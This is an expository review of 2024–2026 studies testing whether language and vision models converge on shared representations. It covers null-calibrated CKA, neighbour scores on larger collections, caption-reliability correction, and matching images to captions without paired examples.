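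Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They argued that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. When they restricted CKA to shared neighbours, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. Their reason for preferring neighbours is sensible, but choosing a measure after another has given a weak result makes the test less demanding. Measuring only neighbours also narrows the finding to which items are close together, rather than the whole kernel.

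Huh and colleagues asked whether their highest score, 0.16, indicates "strong alignment with the remaining gap being 'noise'" or "poor alignment with major differences left to explain", and left the question open.

Agreement scores can be compared with chance, about 0.01, and with the same-modality ceiling, which is the agreement between two good models that process the same kind of data. With k = 1, Koepke and colleagues found scores of about 0.6 between two sizes of OpenLLaMA and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2, compared with 0.058 between OpenLLaMA and DINOv2 on the original 1,024 pairs. Models from the same family share a design and a training method, which raises these ceilings, but the gap is still too large to dismiss as ordinary variation between good models. It could come from information that captions omit or from differences in how the two kinds of model organize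 the same information, and the 2024 scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

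## Does the agreement survive better measurement and newer models?

The highest score from 2024, 0.16, could overstate or understate how much language and vision models have in common. Between them, four studies from 2026 measured how the search over layers, the captions and the size of the collection affect such scores, and tested newer language models.

### Finding the true zero

CKA gives unrelated models a score above zero because of the geometry of high-dimensional vectors. Suppose a model assigned random vectors with thousands of entries to 1,024 items. With so many dimensions, almost any two of these vectors would be nearly perpendicular. The kernel would therefore have large values on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small values everywhere else. A second set of random vectors would produce a kernel with the same pattern, so CKA would rate the two sets as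 similar.

The effect is large for vectors with many entries. If random vectors with d entries vary equally in all directions, their CKA over n items is about d / (d + n). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 for vectors with 1,024 entries and 0.89 for vectors with 8,192. In the 2024 experiment, the vectors had between 0.19 and 8 times as many entries as there were items. Real vectors vary mostly along a few directions, which weakens the effect, but models with more entries per vector still have an advantage.

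Searching over layers also inflates the score. Gröger and colleagues generated random vectors for pairs of imaginary models and took the highest CKA over all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues had done with real models. Imaginary models with 128 layers scored higher than those with two, although none of them had anything in common. Larger language models tend to be both wider and deeper, so width and depth both inflate their scores.

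The remedy, null calibration, is to measure what chance alone produces. The researchers reassign the captions to the images at random and repeat the whole measurement, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this several hundred times, using the same shuffle for every layer each time. The threshold τ is the value that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

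calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. With invented numbers, a small model with a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25 gets a calibrated score of 0.20. A larger one with a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.375 also gets 0.20, so its apparent lead came entirely from chance.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models from the 2024 experiment, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. For each measure, they calculated how strongly agreement correlated with the language model's capability.

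| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The neighbour score hardly changes because its chance level is low and doesn't depend on the width of the vectors. CKA loses about half of its correlation, and the version with a built-in correction loses all of it. The models still agree on both measures, since all 204 pairs score significantly higher with the right captions than with shuffled ones, but the evidence that CKA rises as language models improve largely disappears.

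### Shared neighbours or a shared map?

Gröger and colleagues draw on these results to propose what they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Two models might agree that "kitten" is among the closest neighbours of "cat" without agreeing on how close it is, or on how far both are from "truck". The researchers tested whether models agree on the distances between close neighbours, using a version of CKA that counts only very close items and is sensitive to their exact distances. After calibration, most pairs of models scored no better than chance.

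The name comes from Aristotle's discussion of relatives, things that are what they are in relation to something else. The hypothesis follows from the Platonic one, because two models with the same kernel must have the same neighbours. It is weaker because models can share neighbours and still have different kernels. Gröger and colleagues therefore present it as a refinement. They report that little evidence that the overall arrangements converge remains after calibration, but they don't claim to have shown that the arrangements fail to converge.

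You and colleagues object that CKA differs from the neighbour score in two ways. It takes in the whole set of items, and it depends on distances, which the neighbour score ignores. To separate the two, they used a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items into one network with the smallest total length. The share of links that two models' trees have in common covers the whole set without comparing lengths. After calibration, this share still rose with capability. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, and the same happened with the neighbour score. They conclude that the important difference is between which items are related and how far apart they are, not between local and global structure.

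But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a spanning tree is partly a local measure, because it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the language and vision models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the two trees shared. The measure therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The trees shared more of the other links than chance would produce, but the researchers could not establish that the number of these grows with model size.

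Shi and colleagues also question the calibration. Its threshold comes from the layers that score highest after shuffling, which may not be the layers that agree best with the right captions. A model can therefore lose much of its score because of a layer that had no part in the agreement, if the vectors at that layer vary in many directions. In the LLaMA family, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that convergence of the overall arrangement remains an open question. The dispute doesn't affect the neighbour trend, which remains after calibration either way.

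### From a thousand items to millions

The neighbour score also has a weakness, because a small set may contain no close match for an item. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items but drew the neighbours from much larger collections, first a million Wikipedia images with captions, then 15 million from the web. With k = 10, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 on the original set to 0.008 on the largest. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

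For a photograph of a car in a large set, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both are closer neighbours than the models would find in a smaller set, but they no longer match. Most of the matches that remained in the largest sets were near-duplicates, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently, which the researchers' filter had missed.

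Any score with a fixed k might fall as the set grows, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models of the same modality. With k = 1, these pairs lost at most half of their score, even when the pair was DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which have no training recipe in common. The score between language and vision models fell about fiftyfold. Koepke and colleagues also had Google's Gemini write new descriptions of about 500 words for the million Wikipedia images. Scores were higher with these descriptions but still fell as the set grew.

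However, the score of the language and vision models stayed stable when k grew in proportion to the set, at k = n/100 (10,000 neighbours in a set of a million). The models share coarse structure, because they agree on roughly which hundredth of a large collection an item belongs with. They share little of the fine structure within that hundredth and don't agree on which members are closest to the item.

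Koepke and colleagues use this to reinterpret the Aristotelian hypothesis. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1 per cent, so what Gröger and colleagues called local is already coarse. On this view, the neighbour score, which survives calibration, and the CKA trend, which doesn't, both reflect the same coarse overlap. That is convincing about the word "local", but it doesn't explain why calibration should flatten the trend in one measure and not the other if both mainly capture coarse structure. Shi and colleagues' point about layers would account for the difference.

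In reply to the large-set test, Shi and colleagues also point out that the ten closest items in a bigger set lie at shorter distances, so the fall in the score is at least partly due to a change of scale. Koepke and colleagues similarly describe their test as one of increasingly fine structure. The two groups differ more over what to call the result than over what happened. A score of 0.008 among 15 million items is compatible with the agreement found at longer distances, but it counts against the claim that the two models have the same representation, because identical representations would agree at every distance.

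*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) supports the distinction with a different method. It sorts items into clusters, then measures how closely the two modalities match in the arrangement of the cluster centres and of the items within each cluster. On COCO and on 500,000 Wikipedia items, the centres matched more closely. However, random samples of the same size usually gave results closer to the within-cluster results, which suggests that a small random sample can also pick up some fine structure.

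### Do newer language models agree more?

Huh and colleagues predicted that agreement would keep rising as language models improved. To check, Koepke and colleagues measured 55 open language models against DINOv2 on the original 1,024 items. Nineteen of the models came from the 2024 study, and the other 36 were newer, with the latest, such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, dating from 2025. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the older models' scores to their agreement with DINOv2, then tested how well it predicted the newer models' agreement.

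They report the result as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the newer models' average. A negative value means the line did worse than that guess.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R² for the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.66 |
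| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | −1.75 |

The old trend partly continued for text prediction and common sense. On the other four benchmarks, newer models scored higher than their predecessors without agreeing more with DINOv2. Instruction tuning and similar later training do not explain this, because newer models without such training also departed from the trend. When calibrated CKA or RSA replaced the neighbour score, the trend did not hold on any of the six benchmarks. But the only vision models tested were four sizes of DINOv2, so the test doesn't show what would happen if vision models improved too.

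*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several collections of images. The researchers suspected that Wikipedia captions were a poor basis for measuring agreement, because they are short and noisy and often name a place or person without describing what is visible. One of the collections they used, DOCCI, has long, careful descriptions written by people. For each collection, the researchers calculated the correlation, r, between the models' MMLU scores and their agreement with DINOv3.

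| Captions | r |
|---|---|
| CC3M (short, machine-written) | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia (short, noisy) | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 |
| DOCCI, full length | 0.66 |

Of the four values, only the one for CC3M is not statistically significant. After null calibration, the correlation for the full DOCCI captions was 0.66. It stayed high when a language model cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions need to be clean and informative about what is visible, but not necessarily long. But the shortened captions still describe DOCCI's photographs, so the choice of images could also partly explain the difference from Wikipedia.

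On DOCCI, agreement correlated even more strongly with scores on ARC (0.73), but not significantly with scores on GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that ARC and MMLU draw on knowledge about the world that images also contain, while GSM8K's mathematical word problems depend on it less. If so, agreement with a vision model reflects this kind of knowledge and is a poor guide to a language model's general ability. The GSM8K result also casts doubt on the 2024 finding by Huh and colleagues that agreement rose with GSM8K scores, which may have reflected the general improvement of models at the time.

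The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Koepke and colleagues tested whether the linear trend among older models continues in newer ones, while Herbst and colleagues tested whether agreement correlates with ability across old and new models combined. If agreement rises with ability and then levels off, the linear trend breaks, but the overall correlation can still be positive. Herbst and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation on the Wikipedia captions, where Koepke and colleagues found the levelling off.

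Herbst and colleagues' main results also come from samples of 1,024 items with k = 10. When they tried smaller samples, they reduced k in proportion. Their results therefore don't weaken the evidence that fine agreement collapses in larger sets, or Koepke and colleagues' related finding that, with a million items, the capability trend disappears at k = 10 and reappears at k = n/100. Clean captions may restore the trend in coarse structure, but neither group tested whether they restore it in fine structure.

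### A caption as a noisy measurement

All of these comparisons pair each image with one caption, although many captions would fit. Koepke and colleagues tested images with up to 11 machine-written captions each. When they added the extra captions as separate items, the neighbour score with k = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008. When they instead gave each caption up to 12 generated images, it fell from 0.119 to 0.012. CKA and RSA barely changed in either case.

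The neighbour score falls because a caption's nearest neighbours are now mostly other captions of the same image. The vision model has only one vector for that image, so its neighbours have to be different images. Koepke and colleagues attribute the drop to a fault in the score, not to disagreement between the models. The drop does show that a neighbour score obtained from one-to-one pairs won't carry over to ordinary collections of images and text.

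*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) uses the extra captions instead. A language model's vector for a caption has one part shared by all captions of the scene and another that depends on what the writer mentioned and how. When researchers use a single caption, the second part acts as noise and lowers the score. Psychologists have known a version of this problem since 1904, when Charles Spearman showed that unreliable tests make the correlation between two abilities look weaker than it is.

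Let B stand for the variation between scenes in a model's vectors, and W for the variation among captions of the same scene. The reliability of a single caption is the size of B divided by the size of B + W, so it equals 1 if the wording makes no difference. The two parts can be separated because two captions by different people have only the scene in common. Comparing their vectors across thousands of scenes therefore gives an estimate of B alone. If the noise in the images is unrelated to the noise in the captions, then

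observed CKA = corrected CKA × reliability of the images × reliability of the captions

The corrected CKA is the score expected if a model's vectors were averaged over unlimited captions per scene. Kutlu estimated it for DINOv2 and 16 language models, using 3,200 COCO photographs with five captions each and 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each. Image reliability is 1 for the photographs because every model receives the same file.

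| Language model | Photographs, observed | Caption reliability | Photographs, corrected | Clips, observed | Clips, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.438 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.196 | 0.548 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 | 0.171 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.139 | 0.524 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.075 | 0.350 |

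For Pythia-6.9B, dividing 0.407 by 0.606 gives 0.672. The correction changes the order of the models. MiniLM-L6 is a sentence encoder with only 22 million parameters, trained to assign similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. It has the highest observed score in both collections, well ahead of models 300 times its size. After correction, it falls behind the Pythia models, slightly on the photographs and by more on the clips. Its lead came from being less sensitive to wording. Balestriero and LeCun's good-pair encoder also learned to disregard wording, and they also tested it on single captions, so the same effect could explain part of its lead.

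Correcting for caption reliability also changes the trends with model size. Among the Pythia models, observed agreement fell as the models grew, but the fall came from lower caption reliability, so it isn't good evidence against the Platonic hypothesis. The corrected score rose slightly on the photographs, from 0.655 to 0.672, and stayed almost flat on the clips. In the BLOOM family, observed agreement on the photographs rose with size, and about two thirds of that rise came from better reliability. Neither raw trend reliably shows whether a language model's representation of a scene is becoming more like a vision model's.

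Kutlu tested the method by using two captions per clip to predict the score from averaging 6, 12 or 18 others. The average error was at most 0.004. A similar test on the photographs compared predictions from one half of the images with results from the other half, and had average errors of up to 0.014. This second test missed the standard Kutlu had set in advance, because the uncertainty was too large. Averaging also raised the neighbour score. For Pythia-6.9B, the score on the photographs rose from 0.118 with one caption to 0.211 with five, and the score on the clips rose from 0.038 to 0.154 with 20 captions.

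The correction removes the differences between one person's caption and another's, but it can't recover anything that captioners as a group leave out. If nobody mentions the texture of the wall, for example, collecting more captions won't help. The formula also becomes unreliable when a model's vectors for captions of the same scene have little in common. For one early layer of Pythia-160M, it raised CKA from 0.004 to 0.919, a figure that Kutlu says should not be interpreted. Because the method corrects CKA, which mainly measures the largest directions of variation, we can learn little from it about fine structure.

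### How far below the same-modality ceiling?

Koepke and colleagues tested whether missing detail in captions is the only thing keeping language and vision models from agreeing as closely as two vision models do. They used photographs from ImageNet, with descriptions by Gemini ranging from one sentence to more than a thousand words. Agreement rose with length at first, then levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. By then it had reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA, which compares the order of all the distances.

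They then reduced each model's vectors to their few largest directions of variation. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B was 0.75 with only three directions and 0.55 with all of them. Including the remaining directions hardly lowers the agreement between two vision models or between two language models, so those directions are not just noise. Koepke and colleagues conclude that each modality has a consistent fine structure and that the two structures differ. They describe language and vision models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it.

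When they applied RSA separately to the photographs within each ImageNet category, language and vision models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the vision ceiling, a larger share than for the full ordering. This complicates the idea that disagreement is simply greatest in the finest structure, which would lead us to expect a smaller share. However, these percentages depend on the ceilings as well as the scores, and two vision models may also agree less with each other about photographs of the same kind of thing, which would lower the ceiling.

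Using the neighbour score, Herbst and colleagues found that the shared structure takes up more than three directions. On the Wikipedia items, they needed only about 100 of the thousands of available directions to preserve the agreement, but those directions contain more than a division into a few broad categories.

They also compared separately trained models with models trained on images and captions together. Some of the separately trained pairs scored above 0.3 on COCO and DOCCI, higher than the agreement between CLIP's text and image encoders (0.32 and 0.29). A newer joint model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, scored 0.41 and 0.45, and pairs of models of the same modality reached about 0.5 or more. The separately trained pairs' scores are impressive, but their language models were embedding models, which developers train further to produce useful vectors for whole texts. As with the sentence encoders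 that Maniparambil and colleagues tested in 2024, next-token prediction may not explain all of the agreement.

Kutlu's results show that a raw score for two language models reading the same caption is not a fair ceiling for a text and image pair. Two language models given the same caption can agree about its wording as well as about the scene, an advantage that a language model and a vision model don't have. For pairs of language models on the COCO captions, the median CKA was 0.574 when both received the same caption and 0.193 when they received different captions of the same photograph. The ceilings for language models in the other studies, which usually give both models the same caption, therefore partly reflect agreement about words. Correcting for noise raised the median for different captions to 0.865, so language models do agree closely about scenes.

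Vision ceilings vary even more. In Kutlu's tests on photographs, the vision model that agreed most with DINOv2, excluding related models, was trained on ImageNet labels and scored 0.679. Pythia-6.9B's corrected score was almost the same, at 0.672. MAE, a vision model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, scored only about 0.12, much lower than most of the language models. On the video clips, Pythia-6.9B was further below the ceiling, at 0.546 compared with 0.684. How close a language model comes to the vision models therefore depends on which vision models are the standard and what kind of scenes the captions describe.

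### Where the four studies agree and conflict

The agreement holds up. In every pair that Gröger and colleagues tested, it exceeds what shuffled captions produce, and it persists in sets of millions when neighbourhoods cover about 1 per cent of the set. Using cleaner captions or averaging over several captions makes it stronger. However, none of the studies found the matching kernels that Huh and colleagues derived for their idealized world. The evidence is also much better for shared categories and approximate neighbourhoods than for shared distances or fine distinctions.

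The studies support the claim of shared structure more firmly than the claim that agreement is still growing. The neighbour trend in the older models remains after calibration, but newer models level off on Wikipedia captions, and the correlation on DOCCI doesn't show whether they also level off there. Kutlu's corrected scores for the Pythia family hardly change between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

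The studies also explain the remaining gap differently. Koepke and colleagues attribute it to how each modality organizes what it represents, because longer descriptions stop improving the agreement. Kutlu found that removing noise from the captions eliminates much of the gap in CKA on photographs. Both could be right, because a longer description by one writer is still a single observation, and CKA can be high while the fine structure differs. Averaging many people's captions for each image and then looking for the ten nearest neighbours among millions could separate the two explanations, but none of the four studies did this.

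## Can text and images be matched without paired examples?

The agreement scores described so far depend on knowing which caption belongs to which image. A more direct test of the convergence claim is to withhold the pairing and try to recover it from the kernels alone. An average score can be high even when many items are interchangeable, as rain and wind are in the weather example, but recovering the pairing requires matching individual items correctly. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the structures may differ or the search may have missed the correct pairing.

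### Translation without a dictionary

The idea comes from translation. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Quoc Le and Ilya Sutskever found that a linear map could carry the word vectors of one language onto those of another. Balestriero and LeCun recount that later researchers found rotations that do this without translated pairs, and used them to translate words and then whole sentences. Such searches are fragile. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can fail even when a suitable linear map exists.

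In 2020 the cognitive scientists Brett Roads and Bradley Love extended the idea to pictures. They argued that each concept has its own pattern of similarities to all the others, and that this pattern recurs in text, images and sound. The pattern consists of two similarities when there are three concepts and 99 when there are a hundred, which is why Roads and Love found that the right matching becomes easier to distinguish as concepts are added. Ordinary training, by contrast, needs more examples for every new concept. But the number of possible matchings also grows, so a computer may need far longer to find the right one.

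In 2024, Maniparambil and colleagues matched separately trained vision and language models, but their search started from some known image-text pairs. The next step was to match the models without any known pairs.

### Matching two tables of distances

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, represented each category by two vectors. For dogs, one was the average of a vision model's vectors for photographs of dogs, and the other was the average of a language model's vectors for several phrases naming a dog. They calculated the distances between categories separately for each model, then searched for the way of matching names to groups of photographs that made the two sets of distances most alike.

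Suppose, with invented numbers, that the words "cat" and "dog" are 0.4 apart, "dog" and "truck" are 1.0 apart, and "cat" and "truck" are 1.2 apart. Among three unlabelled groups of photographs, A and B are 1.1 apart, A and C are 0.9 apart, and B and C are 0.5 apart. The words can be assigned to the groups in six ways. The mismatch for each assignment is the sum of the squared differences between matching distances. For the first row, it is (1.1 − 1.2)² + (0.9 − 1.0)² + (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.03.

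| Group A | Group B | Group C | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck | cat | dog | 0.03 |
| truck | dog | cat | 0.11 |
| cat | truck | dog | 0.51 |
| dog | truck | cat | 0.75 |
| cat | dog | truck | 0.83 |
| dog | cat | truck | 0.99 |

The trucks are easy to identify, because putting "truck" anywhere but A gives a mismatch of at least 0.51. The choice between cats and dogs depends only on which of them is slightly further from trucks. If the distances from A to B and from A to C were both 1.0, the first two rows would tie. Blind matching therefore also recovers coarse structure much more reliably than fine structure.

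Ten categories have 3,628,800 possible assignments, which a computer can check one by one. Larger sets have too many to check this way, and no known method solves every such problem efficiently. Schnaus and colleagues developed a solver that could prove it had found the best assignment for up to 40 categories. In one comparison with ten categories, the best assignment was right for all ten, while two standard approximate methods averaged 33.5 and 38 per cent accuracy.

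Matching ten categories at random gets 10 per cent right on average. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the vision model DINOv2 matched 80 per cent of the categories correctly with one sentence encoder. On CINIC-10, which has the same categories but different photographs, it matched 100 per cent with a different encoder. Most of the other vision models also did better than chance.

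In these tests, people had already sorted the photographs into categories. When an algorithm grouped them instead, the best combination of models correctly named 51.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs. That is far above chance, though the method still received a list of the ten names.

For larger sets, the researchers started with two collections of 100 categories and used the true pairing to pick subsets that the vision and language models arranged alike. Accuracy was often high for subsets of fewer than 40 categories, then fell as they added more. Well-matched subsets do exist, but someone without paired data would not know which categories to choose. The 2025 method is therefore limited to short lists of well-separated categories.

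Matching fails when the two models arrange the categories differently, or when two categories have interchangeable positions in the table. Abstract concepts such as freedom of speech may have no counterpart among images. On one of the two collections, accuracy fell faster for DINOv2 than for vision models trained with captions or category labels. This suggests that training a vision model with language helps it arrange fine categories as a language model does.

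Images and text share some structure that can be detected without a trained vision model. Schnaus and colleagues found that shuffling the pairs lowered agreement with a language model even when they replaced the vision model with an untrained network or raw pixel values. They suggest this happens because photographs of related things often have similar colours, as when animals appear against green landscapes. Trained vision models agreed more with the language model, but a match slightly above chance is weak evidence that a vision model has learned anything about the world.

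### From categories to single photographs

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, which Schnaus wrote with Isola and three others, does not use category labels. Its method, GeoWarP, works on tens of thousands of photographs and captions from separate halves of COCO, so no photograph's own caption is included. GeoWarP randomly samples 10,000 photographs and 10,000 captions, sorts each set into 30 clusters, and matches the cluster centres without using any known pairs. It repeats this 30 times with new samples and combines the results into a rough guess about which photographs go with which captions. It then alternates between finding the rotation that best maps the photographs' vectors onto those of their guessed captions and using that rotation to improve the guess.

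To test the rotation, the researchers applied it to new photographs and counted how many captions ended up closer to each photograph than its true caption did. The error is that number as a share of all captions, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Over 21 pairs of vision and language models, the average error was 0.154, meaning that about 6,200 of the roughly 40,500 captions were closer than the true one. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, had an error of 0.0006, or about 24 captions. So GeoWarP usually finds the right kind of scene but not the right caption. It also works when the photographs and captions come from different collections, with an average error of 0.236.

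Yin and colleagues reduced the error by pooling models. All the vision models had processed the same photographs, so the researchers could join their vectors without captions, and they joined the text encoders' vectors in the same way. They then needed only one blind match, between the two pooled sets. When they matched models pair by pair, 68 of 105 attempts had an error above 0.05, which they counted as failure. After pooling, none of the 105 failed, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010. The pooled kernels were also more alike than those of any single pair of models. We would expect this if each model combined a shared structure with its own quirks, though adding models with very different kernels could make the match worse.

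Pooling did not help match X-rays and other medical scans to their captions, or molecules to their descriptions. The error stayed near 0.5 in both cases, even though rotations fitted on true pairs brought it down to 0.15 for the scans and 0.056 for the molecules. The wrong rotations scored better on the search's own measure of fit than the ones fitted on true pairs, so stopping the search too early doesn't explain the failure. The best structural match between two sets of vectors can therefore be false. CKA predicts fairly well which models GeoWarP can match, but calculating it requires pairs, so it can't be used to predict failure when there are none.

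Some fine categories are hard to match even with paired examples. Yin and colleagues used their rotations to name the contents of photographs from ten collections. Accuracy was low for types of aircraft and for traffic signs, even with a rotation fitted on 41,391 true pairs, so missing pairs were not the main obstacle for those categories.

### What the text encoder learned from

Balestriero and LeCun ran GeoWarP with DINOv2 and their own text encoders, including the one trained on good pairs (different descriptions of the same image). They also tested how often the right name was among the five names closest to a photograph, using photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, where chance is 5 per cent.

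| Text encoder | Error on COCO | Right name in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Good pairs, 109 million parameters | 0.018 | 64.4% |
| Bad pairs, same network and texts | 0.026 | 46.7% |
| Next-token prediction, same network and texts | 0.287 | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters | 0.018 | 47.6% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.006 | 68.7% |

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* reported figures of at most 56 per cent across all its settings, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The small encoder reached 64 per cent, which is well above this and close to the result for CLIP's text encoder.

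It is less clear how far this match avoided relying on paired data. GeoWarP received no pairs, but the encoder's training had used images to match texts, most of which a captioning model had written. A similar doubt applies to the 80 per cent on CIFAR-10. Balestriero and LeCun note that the sentence encoder used there, all-mpnet-base-v2, had been trained on a billion sentence pairs, including Flickr and COCO captions.

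Qwen3-8B is better evidence about language prediction because it is an ordinary language model. To get a vector for a caption, the researchers prompted the model to imagine what the scene would look like, then averaged its vectors for the words it generated. Its error on COCO equalled the good-pair encoder's. But the procedure was unreliable on three collections with longer, more detailed captions, and Balestriero and LeCun's small next-token model failed in half of its runs. Predicting text can therefore produce a structure that a computer can match to images without paired examples, but it doesn't do so reliably.

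### How few pairs are enough?

If two models' vectors differ only by a rotation, as in Balestriero and LeCun's theorem, matched pairs are needed only to identify the rotation. In two dimensions, one pair fixes the angle but leaves open whether the map also flips the plane over. A second pair determines whether it does, provided the two vectors do not lie on the same line. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in general, k pairs fix a rotation in k dimensions as long as none of the k vectors is a combination of the others. DINOv2 produces vectors with 768 entries in most of these tests, so fixing the rotation would take 768 pairs.

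They also prove that the rotation can't be recovered from the average and spread of unpaired vectors if the vectors vary equally in all directions, because a round cloud of points looks the same however it is turned. Recovering it requires finer features, such as a dense clump of vehicle vectors on one side. GeoWarP uses such features through its clusters.

Real models agree only approximately, so extra pairs help by averaging out the differences. Unpaired data can also make up for missing pairs. For DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, GeoWarP without pairs did as well as most earlier methods with 100 to 500 pairs. With up to 20 pairs, its error was at least 14 times lower than the best earlier method's. With 1,000 pairs, however, a simple fitted rotation did nearly as well as GeoWarP.

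A model of how children learn words produced similar results. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Aho and colleagues in which a program had been given the words for some pictures and had to match two new words with two new pictures. It chose the matching in which the new words and new pictures had the most similar relations to the known concepts. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with around 21 known concepts and 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent by chance. It did better when it learned the concepts in roughly the order children do than when it learned them in a random order.

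When many paired examples are available, a linear map can be enough to connect images to text. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2023), Jack Merullo and colleagues trained such a map from a vision model's vectors to the input of a language model, leaving both models unchanged. The language model could then caption photographs and answer questions about them. This worked even with a vision model trained only on images. That model conveyed properties such as an animal's size as well as vision models trained with labels or captions did, but those models were better at conveying categories, such as hippo or elephant.

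Success with a rotation is stronger evidence of a shared structure than success with a linear map, which can also stretch the space. Balestriero and LeCun compared three kinds of map in a captioning system. They trained the part that generates captions on text alone and fitted each map on 30,000 Flickr pairs. The scores measure similarity to captions written by people.

| Map | New Flickr photographs | COCO photographs |
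|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.504 | 0.802 |
| Any linear map | 0.531 | 0.635 |
| Small neural network | 0.498 | 0.585 |

The unrestricted linear map did slightly better than the rotation on Flickr but much worse on COCO, so its extra freedom seems to have let it fit peculiarities of Flickr. The rotation carried over to COCO, as expected if the two sets of vectors have nearly the same shape. However, the text encoder in this system was trained on good pairs, so an ordinary language model might not do as well.

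### Transfer between language models

Matching is much easier when both sides are text. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, which translates between the vectors of two text encoders without paired examples. One network converts vectors from the first encoder's format to the second's, another learns to distinguish the converted vectors from real ones, and the two are trained against each other. Vec2vec was unstable, however, and in a later comparison in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, its average error over ten pairs of text encoders was 0.41, not far from chance. GeoWarP and a simpler successor to vec2vec both had errors below 0.001 on the same texts. Separately trained text encoders therefore share structure detailed enough to match individual passages, but no method has yet reliably matched individual images and captions without paired examples.

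*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one language model can use another's vectors. Given "The capital of Germany is", the first model answers "Berlin". The researchers took a second model's vector for "France", rotated and rescaled it, and substituted it for the first model's vector for "Germany". The transfer worked if the first model then answered "Paris".

They tried this on 20 pairs of models, using facts that both models in a pair got right. The median success rate was 41 per cent. When they inserted the first model's own vector for "France" instead, the median was 55 per cent, so most of what could be transferred was preserved between models. Random rotations and other controls succeeded at most 2.2 per cent of the time. Going through a third model hardly reduced the success rate. This is stronger evidence of a common structure than a similarity score, because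 the receiving model has to use the other model's vector to retrieve the right answer.

But Cheng and colleagues used paired examples, fitting each rotation on up to 5,000 facts for which they knew which vectors corresponded. Transfers between language models also don't show that either model is in contact with the world. Such models learn from much of the same writing, and if two of them had wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the transfer would work just as well.

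### Molyneux's question

Huh and colleagues compared a text-only model to the newly sighted person in Molyneux's question, who has to tell a cube from a sphere without touching them. Molyneux and John Locke thought the person could not. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought the person could, if told that one was a cube and the other a sphere. A cube has eight corners and a sphere has none, whether seen or felt, so the person could match the two names to the two objects without paired examples, as in blind matching.

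In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues published an experiment with five young people who had been blind from birth until surgery gave them sight. Soon after the operation, each felt an object and then chose which of two visible objects matched it. They did little better than chance, although they did well when they could see both the sample and the choices, or touch both. They could therefore see well enough to tell the shapes apart, but they could not yet connect what they saw with what they had felt, an ability that then developed quickly.

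The result fits Huh and colleagues' expectation that a language model would need a small amount of paired data to connect its vectors to images. It is less clear whether the result counts against matching by structure alone, because the patients had only just begun to see and may not yet have had a stable arrangement of visual shapes to match. DINOv2, by contrast, has trained on many millions of images. The patients' later improvement is just as hard to interpret, because handling objects while looking at them also provides paired examples.

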